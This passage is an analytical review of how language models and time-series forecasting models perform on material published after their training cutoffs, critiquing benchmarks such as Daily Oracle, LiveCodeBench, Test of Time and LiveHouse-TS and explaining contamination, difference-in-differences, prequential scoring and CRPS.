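In the closed-book setting, average accuracy fell over the five years from 64.68% to 50.74% on true-or-false questions and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice questions. Dai and colleagues report drops of 21.55% and 11.33%, which are relative to the starting scores. In percentage points, the drops are 13.9 and 6.6.

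Two of the eight models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, often refused to make a prediction, and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. On true-or-false questions from 2024 they scored 41% and 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. From 2020 to 2024, yearly average accuracy on these questions fell by 11.9 points across all eight models and by 9.5 points across the other six. Refusals therefore don't explain the whole decline, and Dai and colleagues also found that it persisted when they left refusals out.

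The questions seem to have changed as well. Every model was less accurate on later questions, even Gemma-2-2B, which has a cutoff of July 2024 but got 50.7% of the multiple-choice questions from 2021 right and only 45.2% of those from 2023. Accuracy also started falling faster around September 2021 for all the models, whatever their cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suggest that training data contain less text from after that date, partly because more websites now block the programs that collect it. In that case the models would be missing knowledge, but harder questions would produce the same pattern.

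Most models declined even in the gold article setting, where the best scores were around 90%. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations are out of date and that developers need to keep training them on new text. They may be right, but because the articles contained the answers, the decline could equally mean that the later articles or questions were harder to understand. Testing a retrained reference model on the same questions would help to decide between these explanations.

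The models used to write and check the questions also changed in September 2024, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The final months of the series, which matter most for comparing its beginning and end, therefore contain questions written by a different model. Dai and colleagues also warn that using an outdated model to write questions may introduce that model's biases into the questions and the wrong options.

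Some of the questions do not require prediction. One published example asks how many US states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, which astronomers had worked out years earlier. When four people reviewed a sample of 60 questions, their agreement on whether the answer could have been known in advance was hardly better than chance.

### Comparing two models with different cutoffs

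The results by year and model can be used to roughly separate the effects of outdated knowledge from those of changed questions. The tested version of GPT-4 has a cutoff of April 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a cutoff of April 2024, so most of 2023 falls after GPT-4's cutoff but before Claude's. These are their scores on the multiple-choice questions.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
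|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.60% | 70.62% | 66.76% | 56.36% | 51.63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.86% | 77.67% | 74.32% | 69.37% | 61.84% |

From 2022 to 2023, GPT-4 lost 10.40 points and Claude lost 4.95. If Claude's loss shows how much harder the questions became, the remaining 5.45 points of GPT-4's loss come from outdated knowledge. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two models would have lost the same number of points if both had been trained on text from 2023.

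The earlier years make that assumption plausible, though nobody can check it directly. The changes in the two models' scores differed by only 0.8 points from 2020 to 2021 and 0.5 points from 2021 to 2022, when both models were within their training periods. In 2024, when Claude also passed its cutoff, it lost 7.5 points and GPT-4 lost 4.7. With about 2,900 multiple-choice questions a year, the standard error of the 5.45-point estimate is below two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

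On the true-or-false questions, GPT-4 gained 0.18 points from 2022 to 2023 while Claude lost 3.67, so the same calculation would imply that passing its cutoff improved GPT-4's score by 3.85 points. The assumption is clearly unsafe here, because GPT-4 had lost 6.1 points the year before and Claude only 1.8. The choice of comparison model also matters. Replacing Claude with Gemma-2-2B, which lost 1.61 points on multiple-choice questions in 2023, would raise the estimate for those questions from 5.45 points to 8.79. The multiple-choice result is decent evidence that outdated knowledge lowered GPT-4's score, but it doesn't establish by how much.

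### Remembering and forecasting

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, built a similar benchmark, FreshBench, from questions posted on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. They compared each model's accuracy on questions from before its release with its accuracy on questions from each two-month period afterwards. Because the boundary is the release date, none of the later answers were in the training data, but events between the training cutoff and the release count as old even if the model was not trained on them.

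The June 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 60% of questions from before its release and 39% of those from the first period after it. On questions from more than a year later, it still got 36% right. Almost all of the drop came at once, whereas a gradual loss of relevant knowledge would have produced a steadier decline. The answers to many of the older questions had appeared in the news before the model's release, so it could have recalled them, but it had to forecast the answers to the later ones. Much of the drop probably reflects this difference between recall and forecasting.

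Zhu and colleagues also conclude that powerful models decline faster. The November 2023 version of GPT-4, for example, fell from 66% to between 36% and 47%, while the small model Phi-2 fell from 31% to between 15% and 29%. GPT-4's larger drop doesn't show that its ability to forecast deteriorated faster, however, because a model that remembers more can fall further when memory stops helping.

Dai and colleagues argue that questions from forecasting sites are poor for measuring trends, because there are few from the early years and the mix of topics changes. When they tested this on questions from five such sites, accuracy fluctuated with no clear trend. Only 28% of a sample of 50 questions were well defined, and Dai and colleagues attribute much of the noise to poor questions. But a smaller, filtered set also showed no clear trend, so the smooth decline on Daily Oracle may be partly due to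 how its questions were produced.

### Leaked programming problems

Factual questions depend on knowledge that goes out of date, but programming problems written months apart usually require the same skills, so *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses them to detect contamination. Jain and colleagues collected 511 dated problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, almost all from the websites LeetCode and AtCoder. A model solves a problem only if its program passes all the tests. If a model does much worse on problems from after its training cutoff, Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that it had seen the earlier ones in training.

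The clearest case was DeepSeek-Base-33B, from a family of models released in September 2023. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May and almost none of those from September. The benchmark has only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, so monthly scores are noisy, but a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a November 2023 cutoff, also did worse on LeetCode problems from that month onwards.

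Two comparisons make it unlikely that the later problems were simply harder. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ends in April 2023, so all the problems were new to it, and Jain and colleagues found that its scores did not change drastically from month to month. Scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly stable for all the models, including those whose LeetCode scores had dropped. A leak of LeetCode problems into some models' training data explains both findings.

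Scores don't always drop at the cutoff, though. Anthropic's Claude 3 models have a cutoff of August 2023, and their scores also showed no drastic change, even though the problems from May to August could have been in their training data. Either those problems were missing from the data or the models hadn't memorized them. A model may therefore have seen the questions even if its scores don't drop.

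Jain and colleagues compare models only on problems published after all the models' training cutoffs. For DeepSeek's models, this removes an error in the May scores, which overstated their ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The drop from May to September therefore reflects a flaw in the original test and is not evidence of poor temporal robustness.

### Two kinds of question from the same papers

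Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) showed in *Test of Time* that the way evaluators write questions can determine whether a model's accuracy drops on material from after its training cutoff. They started from 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted online from May 2023 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into 1,643 questions, each with a single correct answer that takes several steps of reasoning to reach. They then tested eight models from four families, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

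The models' accuracy was on average 2.19 points higher on questions from papers after the cutoff than on questions from older papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78 points. If the models had benefited from reading the older papers, they should have done worse on the newer ones. All eight models improved in physics, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. In mathematics, six improved, while Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.2 points and o3-mini lost 3.5.

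The confidence interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 16 results, one per model and subject, as independent, even though the models answered the same questions. If the later papers yielded easier questions, all the scores would rise together. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones. Without a separate measure of difficulty, the result can't show that models get better after their cutoffs, or even that their ability stayed the same.

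For the second kind of question, the researchers removed five important terms from summaries of papers from the same source and asked models to fill the gaps. A language model judged the answers. Three models tested on 400 of the papers scored between 0.7 and 2.3 points lower on those from after their cutoffs. With five gaps per paper, sampling error alone could explain differences of this size. On papers from RealMath, an earlier mathematics benchmark, three other models dropped by between 3.5 and 5.3 points, which is stronger evidence that performance on this kind of question falls after the cutoff.

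A further experiment used OLMo 2, a language model whose developers have published its training data. The researchers chose 40 papers that they knew it had been trained on and wrote one fill-in question and one reasoning question about each. They then ranked a sample of 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affects a particular answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions and 17.5% of the reasoning questions. The sample is small, but the difference is large. Training on a paper may help a model little when a question asks for something the text doesn't state directly.

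The researchers also had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems while keeping the solution method the same. In one example, two numbers in an array that must add up to a target became two weights in a list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on newer problems than on older ones in the original wording, but their scores showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions.

*Test of Time* presents this as evidence that a drop after the cutoff is an unreliable sign of contamination. The drop can indeed disappear even when the training data contained the source, so its absence doesn't rule out contamination. But the rewriting result also supports Jain and colleagues' explanation of the original drop. If models did better on the older problems because they recognized the wording, changing the wording should remove that advantage. Newer problems that were actually harder should have stayed harder after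 the rewriting, since the solutions were the same.

Rewording helped less on questions about recent events. On multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's archive of current events, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.6 points lower on events after its training cutoff with the original wording and 5.0 points lower with new wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, and GPT-4 went from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.8. GPT-4o-mini's remaining loss is consistent with missing knowledge, because rewording a question cannot supply information about an event the model never read about.

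### Looking for leaks without using dates

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-Fair*, kept their questions private instead of relying on training cutoffs. They assembled a bank of more than 220,000 questions from Chinese university exams and gave each model a fresh sample of 1,000. They tested nearly 60 models over the 30 months to the end of 2025.

The researchers tested a fixed version of each model, usually within a week of its release, so the rising scores in their charts come from newer models replacing older ones. Although the study is longitudinal, it therefore doesn't show how any one model's performance changes over time. The researchers also divided each model's score by a reference model's score on the same questions, which helps with comparisons between samples.

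To look for contamination, Zhang, Shen and colleagues removed part of each question and counted how often a model could restore it. DeepSeek-V3 restored 136 of 1,000 questions from C-Eval, a public benchmark of Chinese exam questions, and 80 from the private bank. The model should not have seen the private questions, so 80 is roughly how many it can restore by guessing, and the excess of 56 suggests that it had memorized some of C-Eval. GPT-4o's excess was only 14. OpenAI's o3-mini restored fewer questions from C-Eval (45) than from the private bank (75), so leakage varied considerably between models.

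The evidence that this leakage distorted the rankings is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro ranked two places higher on C-Eval than on Zhang, Shen and colleagues' own test, and the researchers say that these two models had the highest completion counts. But DeepSeek-V3 restored more C-Eval questions than Doubao-1.5-Pro (136 versus 117) and ranked two places lower on C-Eval than on their test. The comparison covers only six models, and the two tests use different questions, which could change the order without any leak.

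Zhang, Shen and colleagues have since published the whole question bank. Other researchers can now check the work, but developers can also include the questions in training data, so future models may have seen them before being tested.

Another approach is to check what each model knows before drawing conclusions from dates. *FutureBench* (2026) has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024 and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026. It first tests each model on every question without supporting text and records which it gets right. Few answers about the later events were correct, as expected, but the check also identifies older events that a model doesn't know. An evaluator who assumed a model knew everything from before its cutoff would misclassify those.

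### Declines that begin before the cutoff

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) supports the idea that models' knowledge starts to decline for material published well before their training cutoff. It tested models, including GPT-5, on current medical guidelines and grouped the results by the year of each guideline. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line from older to newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. A plausible reason is that other texts have had more time to cite and repeat the older guidelines, so they appear more often in the training data.

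*LibEvoBench* (2026) offers a better-controlled version of this finding. It tests whether models can write code for successive versions of software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. Some functions change between versions and others stay the same. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have training cutoffs after the release of every version tested, yet their scores on the changing functions fell towards the newest versions. Scores on the unchanged functions stayed flat, so a general increase in difficulty is unlikely to be the cause. *LibEvoBench* attributes the decline to how little code for the newest versions existed when developers trained the models.

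Greater capability did not slow this decline. Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, trained on the same data, had curves of almost the same shape, with the more capable models higher at every point. If this holds more widely, a buyer who chooses a larger model from the same family will get more correct answers, but accuracy will fall just as fast on newer material.

These results make Dai and colleagues' explanation of the early declines on Daily Oracle more credible. They also mean that comparing scores before and after the cutoff understates the effect of missing knowledge, because models already lack some knowledge of the months just before the cutoff. Comparing material from well before the cutoff with material from well after it would measure the effect better, provided the difficulty has stayed the same.

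*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine recent models on puzzles that people had posted online. All nine did worse on the 56 newest puzzles than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier, by between 6 and 24 points. But Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which lost 6, 16 and 24 points respectively, have training cutoffs late enough to cover the newest puzzles. Their drops therefore can't come from the puzzles being published after their training. With so few new puzzles, only the three largest of the nine drops exceeded twice their standard error, and two of those belonged to models with late cutoffs. The drops are therefore at least as likely to come from the new puzzles being harder as from the models not having seen them in training.

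*FinCutBench* (2026) has 45 monthly sets of 200 questions on financial reports, economic indicators and market data. To control for changes in difficulty, it includes four sizes of Qwen2.5, all released before the months tested and so too old to have been trained on any of the answers. If the questions get harder, these models should lose accuracy too.

| Model | Points lost between the first and last four months | Points lost by the older models | Difference, with 95% interval |
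|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8 | 3.3 | 43.5 (39.2 to 47.7) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2 | 3.9 | 46.3 (42.2 to 50.5) |

This is the same calculation as for GPT-4 and Claude, with a comparison group that never had the answers. Its one weakness is that models that mostly guess have little accuracy to lose, so their scores might barely fall even if the questions became much harder. Still, the mix of question types stayed the same every month, so it would be surprising if the questions had become hard enough to explain a loss of more than 40 points. Very capable models from 2026 therefore still lose a lot of accuracy when questions ask for new facts that they can't work out by reasoning.

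The size of the loss depends heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra lost about half of the available points on financial facts, whereas the models in *Test of Time* lost nothing on average on questions that required reasoning from theorems.

### What search restores

Many people now use language models that can search for information, so a test without search may overstate the drop in performance they see on newer material. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 2,756 medical cases in English and Chinese, collected from four online medical communities where verified doctors had answered patients' questions. Language models converted the doctors' advice into a list of criteria for each case, and a model's score depends on how many criteria its answer meets.

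Of the 38 models tested, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set. The largest drop was 3.99 points. Because the full set includes the newer cases, this comparison understates the difference between older and newer cases. If a quarter of the cases were newer than a model's cutoff, for example, a drop of 3.99 points from the full set would mean a difference of 5.3 points.

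Yan and colleagues say the drops confirm the risk of contamination, but outdated medical knowledge or harder cases could explain them equally well. To investigate, the researchers tested six models on the cases from January 2026, with and without retrieval, which adds relevant medical texts to the question.

| Model | All cases, no retrieval | January 2026, no retrieval | January 2026, with retrieval |
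|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

Retrieval helped every model, recovering the whole loss for Qwen3-14B, about two thirds of it for GLM-4.5 and only about a seventh for GPT-5.2. Yan and colleagues conclude that the failures on new cases come partly from missing knowledge. But they don't report what retrieval does for the older cases. If it raised scores there by the same amount, the gap between old and new cases would not shrink, and retrieval would just be a general aid.

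Their error analysis also suggests that missing knowledge played a limited role. Among the 100 cases on which each leading model scored worst, gaps in knowledge accounted for at most 8% of failures. Between 35% and 48% came from failing to fit the advice to the patient's circumstances, such as other illnesses. More medical texts won't necessarily correct that kind of mistake, which may be why GPT-5.2 gained so little.

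Retrieval also has to be current and relevant. On Daily Oracle, Mixtral-8x7B did better when the search program could use more recent articles, and its accuracy dropped soon after the date of the last article available. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the retrieved articles than without them. Scores declined over the five years whatever the date limit on the articles. On the exam questions in *LLMEval-Fair*, where most answers don't change from year to year, web search raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.23 points.

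To learn how a system with search will perform on newer material, an evaluator has to test the whole system, including the search program and its sources. If the score falls, running the same questions with the right documents supplied can show whether the search failed to find them or the model failed to use them. Running both older and newer questions with and without search would show whether search reduces the decline or just raises scores on both sets.

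## Scoring forecasts before the answers exist

Evaluators can avoid leaked answers by asking models to predict events before they happen, because training data can't contain outcomes that don't exist yet. Measured quantities such as temperatures, prices and electricity demand suit this approach well, because the correct answers arrive every hour or every day and nobody has to write questions.

### Prequential evaluation

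The statistician A. P. Dawid described this way of testing in 1984 under the name "prequential", short for "predictive sequential". It repeats four steps:

1. The model predicts the next outcome from the history so far.
2. The outcome arrives.
3. The evaluator compares the two and records the loss.
4. The outcome joins the history, and the model makes its next prediction.

The simplest running score is the average of all losses to date, but it reacts slowly. If a classifier makes 100 mistakes in a row after 10,000 correct predictions, its average error rate is still only 1%. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On Evaluating Stream Learning Algorithms*, compared two ways of giving recent losses more weight. One averages only the losses in a recent window, such as the last thousand. The other, which is faster and needs less memory, uses a fading factor α, a number slightly below 1 that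 shrinks the old losses at every step. With L_i as the loss on prediction i, and S₀ = B₀ = 0,

S_i = L_i + αS_(i−1)

B_i = 1 + αB_(i−1)

P_i = S_i / B_i

S_i is the faded sum of losses, B_i is the faded number of predictions, and P_i is the current error. The evaluator only has to store S and B. In this example, a classifier is right twice and then wrong twice, and α is 0.5, far lower than anyone would use in practice.

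| Prediction | Loss | S | B | Faded error P | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a more realistic α of 0.999, B approaches 1 / (1 − α) = 1,000, and the latest 1,000 predictions carry about 63% of the weight.

Gama and colleagues were mainly interested in models that keep learning from each outcome after the evaluator scores their prediction. The forecasting models in the rest of this section have fixed weights, although each forecast starts from the latest history. If the error of such a model rises, the cause must therefore lie in the data.

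### What the order of events rules out

Collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist rules out leaked answers. *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) identifies two kinds of leak in tests of forecasting models. In the simpler kind, the training data contain the test series itself, because developers use the same public datasets for training and testing. In the other, which is hard to remove from a fixed test, the training data contain a different series from the same period that tends to move with the test series.

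*TS-Arena* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a live benchmark for energy forecasts, gives the example of bus and metro passengers. A model trained on a city's bus figures for one month has learned something about metro use in that month, even if it never saw the metro figures. It wouldn't have this advantage in real use, because nobody has bus figures from the future. Keeping the metro figures secret doesn't remove the advantage, but it disappears if the model has to forecast a month that hasn't happened yet.

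The history that a model receives still needs some care. Agencies often publish measurements late or correct them afterwards, so a value dated before the forecast may not have been available then. Wen and colleagues therefore include a value only if its publisher had already released it when the model made the forecast.

Even when forecasts are made before the outcomes exist, some periods are harder to forecast than others. A river's flow, for example, is easier to forecast in a dry month than in a stormy one. To check whether a harder period explains a rise in a model's error, evaluators can score a simple reference forecast on the same outcomes, such as the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same hour of the previous day. Suppose the reference's squared error is 4 in the dry month and 16 in the stormy one. If the model's error rises from 1 to 4, it is still a quarter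 of the reference's, and the weather probably explains the rise. If it rises from 1 to 8, it is now half of the reference's, and the model has lost much of its advantage.

Comparing a model with the seasonal naive forecast partly controls for how difficult the data is to predict. A retrained model is a better control, but the seasonal naive forecast takes almost no compute. However, when a daily pattern breaks down, the seasonal naive forecast becomes much less accurate, and a mediocre model will look good by comparison.

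### Forecasting models and how to score them

A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained on many different series. It can forecast a new series from its recent history without further training. TS-Arena's *Models* page lists Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM, Salesforce's Moirai, Datadog's Toto and NX-AI's TiRex, among others. TimesFM was trained on about 100 billion data points. These models take the latest data as input for every forecast, so they should suffer less from drift than a language model that relies on what it learned in training. They can still fail when a series starts to behave in ways their training data didn't cover.

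Several scores measure point error, the distance between a single forecast value and the outcome. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count heavily. MAPE is the average error as a percentage of the outcome. MASE divides the average error by the error of a simple repeat-the-past forecast on the historical data, so it can be used to compare series with different units.

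Many models also forecast a whole probability distribution, which matters to someone who has to decide how much spare electricity to buy. The usual score for a distribution is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the probability the forecast assigns to an outcome of z or less, y is the actual outcome, and 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. Suppose four models all predict a demand of 90 units but differ in how certain they are, and the actual demand is 100.

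| Forecast | Point error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 90 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Normal distribution, mean 90, standard deviation 2 | 10 | 8.9 |
| Normal distribution, mean 90, standard deviation 10 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Normal distribution, mean 90, standard deviation 30 | 10 | 8.3 |

The third model does best because its stated uncertainty matches the size of its mistake. For a forecast that gives a single value with certainty, the CRPS is the absolute error.

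In practice, evaluators usually estimate the CRPS from nine quantiles, the values that the forecast expects the outcome to stay below with probability 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. With q_τ as the quantile for probability τ,

CRPS ≈ (2/9) × Σ ρ_τ, where ρ_τ = τ(y − q_τ) if y ≥ q_τ, and (1 − τ)(q_τ − y) if y < q_τ

### Impermanent

Garza and colleagues built their live benchmark, Impermanent, from activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They took the 400 projects with the most stars, which users give to projects they like, and counted four kinds of event in each: reported problems, proposed code changes, code uploads and new stars. Models forecast hourly counts for the next day and daily counts for the next week, and are also tested on weekly and monthly counts. Many of these counts stay near zero for a long time and then jump, so they are a demanding test of how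 models handle sudden change.

In the results up to February 12, 2026, four foundation models ranked above seven simpler methods. TimesFM was clearly first on CRPS, with an average rank of 2.0, while Moirai, TiRex and Chronos-2 were almost level at 4.2 to 4.3. On MASE, all four were close, with TiRex narrowly first.

Garza and colleagues divide each score by that of a model that always predicts zero, so a score below 1 is better than predicting zero. TimesFM's median MASE was 0.61, but its median CRPS was 1.06, and the other three foundation models had median CRPS scores above 2. Although TimesFM ranked first on CRPS, its forecast distributions were typically slightly worse than a flat prediction of no activity.

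The results also cover very little time. The hourly forecasts began on February 8, four days before the snapshot, and the daily and weekly ones began in January. The monthly forecasts start on October 1, 2025, but Amazon released Chronos-2 on October 17, so that model's first monthly forecast must have been made after its start date. Four days to four months of data can show which model forecasts well, but can hardly show whether any of them is getting worse.

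### The reversal in LiveHouse-TS

The clearest claim that live evaluation reveals robustness comes from LiveHouse-TS, which Wen and colleagues presented in August 2026. It draws on 17 public time series, and the published results use the ten that arrived without gaps in June 2026. They include the price of bitcoin, air pollution in Shanghai, the flow of the Potomac River, wave heights, earthquake counts and visits to a Wikipedia article. Outside developers run their models on their own computers. LiveHouse-TS sends each model the recent history of a series under a meaningless label, so the model can't look up which series it is forecasting.

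Wen and colleagues tested eight foundation models and four classical methods, and they added two measures meant for live data. Temporal stability is the standard deviation of a model's error s_t over T periods:

Stability = √[ Σ (s_t − s̄)² / (T − 1) ]

The improvement measure compares successive forecasts of the same future value, made as its date approaches. Each pair of forecasts scores −1 if the later one had the smaller error and +1 if it had the larger one, and the measure is the average over all pairs. A score of −1 means that the forecasts always improved. Lower is better on both measures.

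Three fixed benchmarks give these models similar CRPS rankings. Chronos-2 comes first on all three, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, while Sundial and the older Chronos-Bolt are near the bottom. The live CRPS results looked very different. The table gives each foundation model's average rank among the twelve methods.

| Model | RMSE | CRPS | Stability | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 | 2.40 | 2.95 |
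| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 | 10.50 | 7.45 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 3.15 | 3.60 | 4.40 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 7.10 | 3.90 | 4.80 | 6.00 |
| TabPFN-TS | 5.80 | 4.70 | 2.80 | 4.80 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 | 5.80 | 9.60 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 | 6.90 | 8.50 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 | 5.30 | 9.20 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that robustness to drift "largely explains" the reversal and that fixed benchmarks do not detect it. If they are right, this would be strong evidence for premise 3, because a buyer relying on the old scores would have chosen the wrong model.

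### Whether the reversal is real

On live RMSE, the first column of the table, TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-2 and TiRex take the top three places, just as they do on the fixed benchmarks. The reversal appears only in CRPS, which is a reason to doubt it. The differences in CRPS are too large for Wen and colleagues' explanation to be convincing, although it is possible in principle that a model is right about the most likely value and wrong about its own uncertainty. These are some of the results for the bitcoin price.

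| Model | RMSE, in dollars | MAPE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 484 | 1.0% | 0.112 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 485 | 1.0% | 0.136 |
| ETS, a classical method | 543 | 1.0% | 0.099 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 569 | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| Toto-1.0 | 1,162 | 1.1% | 0.010 |
| Sundial | 1,344 | 2.0% | 0.018 |

Chronos-2's CRPS is 14 times Moirai-2.0's, although their point errors are similar. Sundial's point errors are at least twice Chronos-2's, yet its CRPS is about a sixth as large. For the last three models, the CRPS is close to the percentage error, which suggests that it is expressed as a fraction of the price. If Chronos-2's CRPS were on the same scale and its forecasts were roughly normal, the standard deviation of its next-day forecasts would have to be almost half the price of bitcoin.

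The way LiveHouse-TS converts models' outputs to a common form could explain only part of the fourteenfold gap in CRPS. According to the main text and one appendix, LiveHouse-TS treats a model that supplies only a single value as completely certain of it. According to another appendix, it adds simulated uncertainty to such forecasts instead. If the outcome lies above the median forecast, the five quantiles from 10% to 50% contribute at least 2/9 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5), or one third, of the median's error to CRPS. If the outcome lies below, the quantiles from 50% to 90% contribute at least the same share. A forecast treated as certain scores the whole error, which is at most three times as much. Allowing for Chronos-2's slightly larger errors, treating it as certain could therefore have made its CRPS at most about four times Moirai-2.0's.

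More likely, the CRPS figures are on different scales. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and all four classical methods have high values, while the other five foundation models have low ones. The appendices describe two versions of the score, one computed on normalized data and one based on a weighted quantile loss, and mixing them could produce this pattern.

The same two groups also appear to have faced different data. For the temperature at San Francisco airport, the first group's stability figures all lie between 25.7 and 27.4, and the second group's between 0.7 and 3.9. Chronos-2 and the seasonal naive forecast have little in common, so their errors would be unlikely to vary by nearly the same amount unless one event, such as a sudden change in the weather or a faulty reading, dominated both records. That event seems to be missing from the other five models' records. On the Wikipedia series,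 those five have improvement scores of −1, 0, 0.333, 1 and 1, values that four forecasts would produce, while Chronos-2's score of 0.704 requires a longer record.

Wen and colleagues' later appendices support this reading. They compare each pair of models only on forecasts that both made, and the reversal disappears. Chronos-2 has the highest average win rate overall at 67.1%, followed by TiRex at 66.8% and TimesFM-2.5 at 60.9%. On CRPS alone, Chronos-2 is again first at 63.4%, followed by TiRex at 61.5% and Moirai-2.0 at 54.6%.

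Their weekly CRPS rankings also contradict the main result. Over weeks 27 to 30, the lead passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. Those weeks fall almost entirely in July, so the order may really have changed after June. If it did, the June ranking was out of date within weeks, and it would make little sense to call its winners robust. Chance alone would also produce some movement from week to week.

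In LiveHouse-TS's fairest comparison, the top models are the ones fixed benchmarks had already identified as leaders. LiveHouse-TS therefore doesn't show that fixed benchmarks pick the wrong models, and this result counts against premise 3 as far as ranking is concerned.

### What the stability score measures

The stability score would be a poor measure of robustness even with matched data, because a model that is consistently poor counts as stable. Suppose one model's errors in four successive weeks are 1, 2, 1 and 2, and another's are always 5. The first has a stability score of 0.58 and the second a perfect 0, although the second model's error is at least two and a half times as large every week.

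The stability score can also penalize inaccuracy a second time. Wen and colleagues compute it from squared errors, so if one model's errors are twice another's every week, its standard deviation is four times as large. It then looks far less stable, even though both models reacted to the changing data in the same proportion. This may partly explain the results for Toto-1.0, which ranks last of the twelve methods on both RMSE and stability but second on CRPS. Those rankings don't fit the claim that stability explains the live CRPS ranking.

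The improvement figures have a different problem. Wen and colleagues defined the measure as following several forecasts of the same future value, but the published figures follow a model's error from one forecasting task to the next, so they show whether the later tasks happened to be easier. On bitcoin, Chronos-2 scores 0.56 and so appears to get worse over time, but the seasonal naive forecast scores 0.48 and a moving average 0.46. Neither simple rule can go out of date as a trained model can, so the price probably became harder to forecast.

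LiveHouse-TS already computes something more useful, the gain over the seasonal naive forecast on the same outcomes:

Gain = 100 × (MSE_naive − MSE_model) / (MSE_naive + MSE_model)

MSE is the average squared error. In the river example, the gain is 60 in the dry month. In the stormy month, it stays at 60 if the model's error rises from 1 to 4, but drops to 33 if the error rises to 8. Tracking this gain over time would distinguish a harder month from a failing model much better than the standard deviation of the raw error does, although the gain is affected by the weaknesses of the seasonal naive forecast.

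### Models that join late

A live benchmark can't score a newly released model on earlier periods without giving up its protection against leaks. Models that join at different times therefore have averages that cover different periods and aren't comparable. Suppose model X joins in January and model Y in July. X has an average error of 1.0 in the calm first half of the year and 3.0 in the turbulent second half, while Y has an average error of 2.5 in the second half. X's average for the year is 2.0, so it looks better than Y, even though Y was more accurate in the months when both made forecasts.

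The first results for TS-Arena are a similar case. The benchmark covers 186 series on electricity prices, consumption and generation. In each round, models have 15 minutes or an hour to submit a forecast, and submissions close before the next measurement exists. For the first results, however, Meyer and colleagues ran the models afterwards on data from 2025, and tested each one only on data from its release date onwards. This keeps later data out of a model's training, but the researchers could already see the outcomes, which they couldn't have done with forecasts submitted in advance.

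Chronos-2 joined in October and had an average MASE of 0.732. The smallest version of Chronos-Bolt ran all year and had a slightly better average of 0.722. But TS-Arena ranked models by Elo ratings, a chess system based on head-to-head results, and compared two models only in rounds that both had entered. Chronos-2 had the higher rating, 1289 to 1194, a difference that corresponds to winning about 63% of rounds.

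Part of this discrepancy may arise because Elo ratings count wins but ignore their size. When each model joined probably matters too. Among the four top-rated models, TiRex joined in May and had an average MASE of 0.682, while the other three joined between September and November and had averages between 0.732 and 0.767. We would expect this gap if the last months of the year were harder to forecast.

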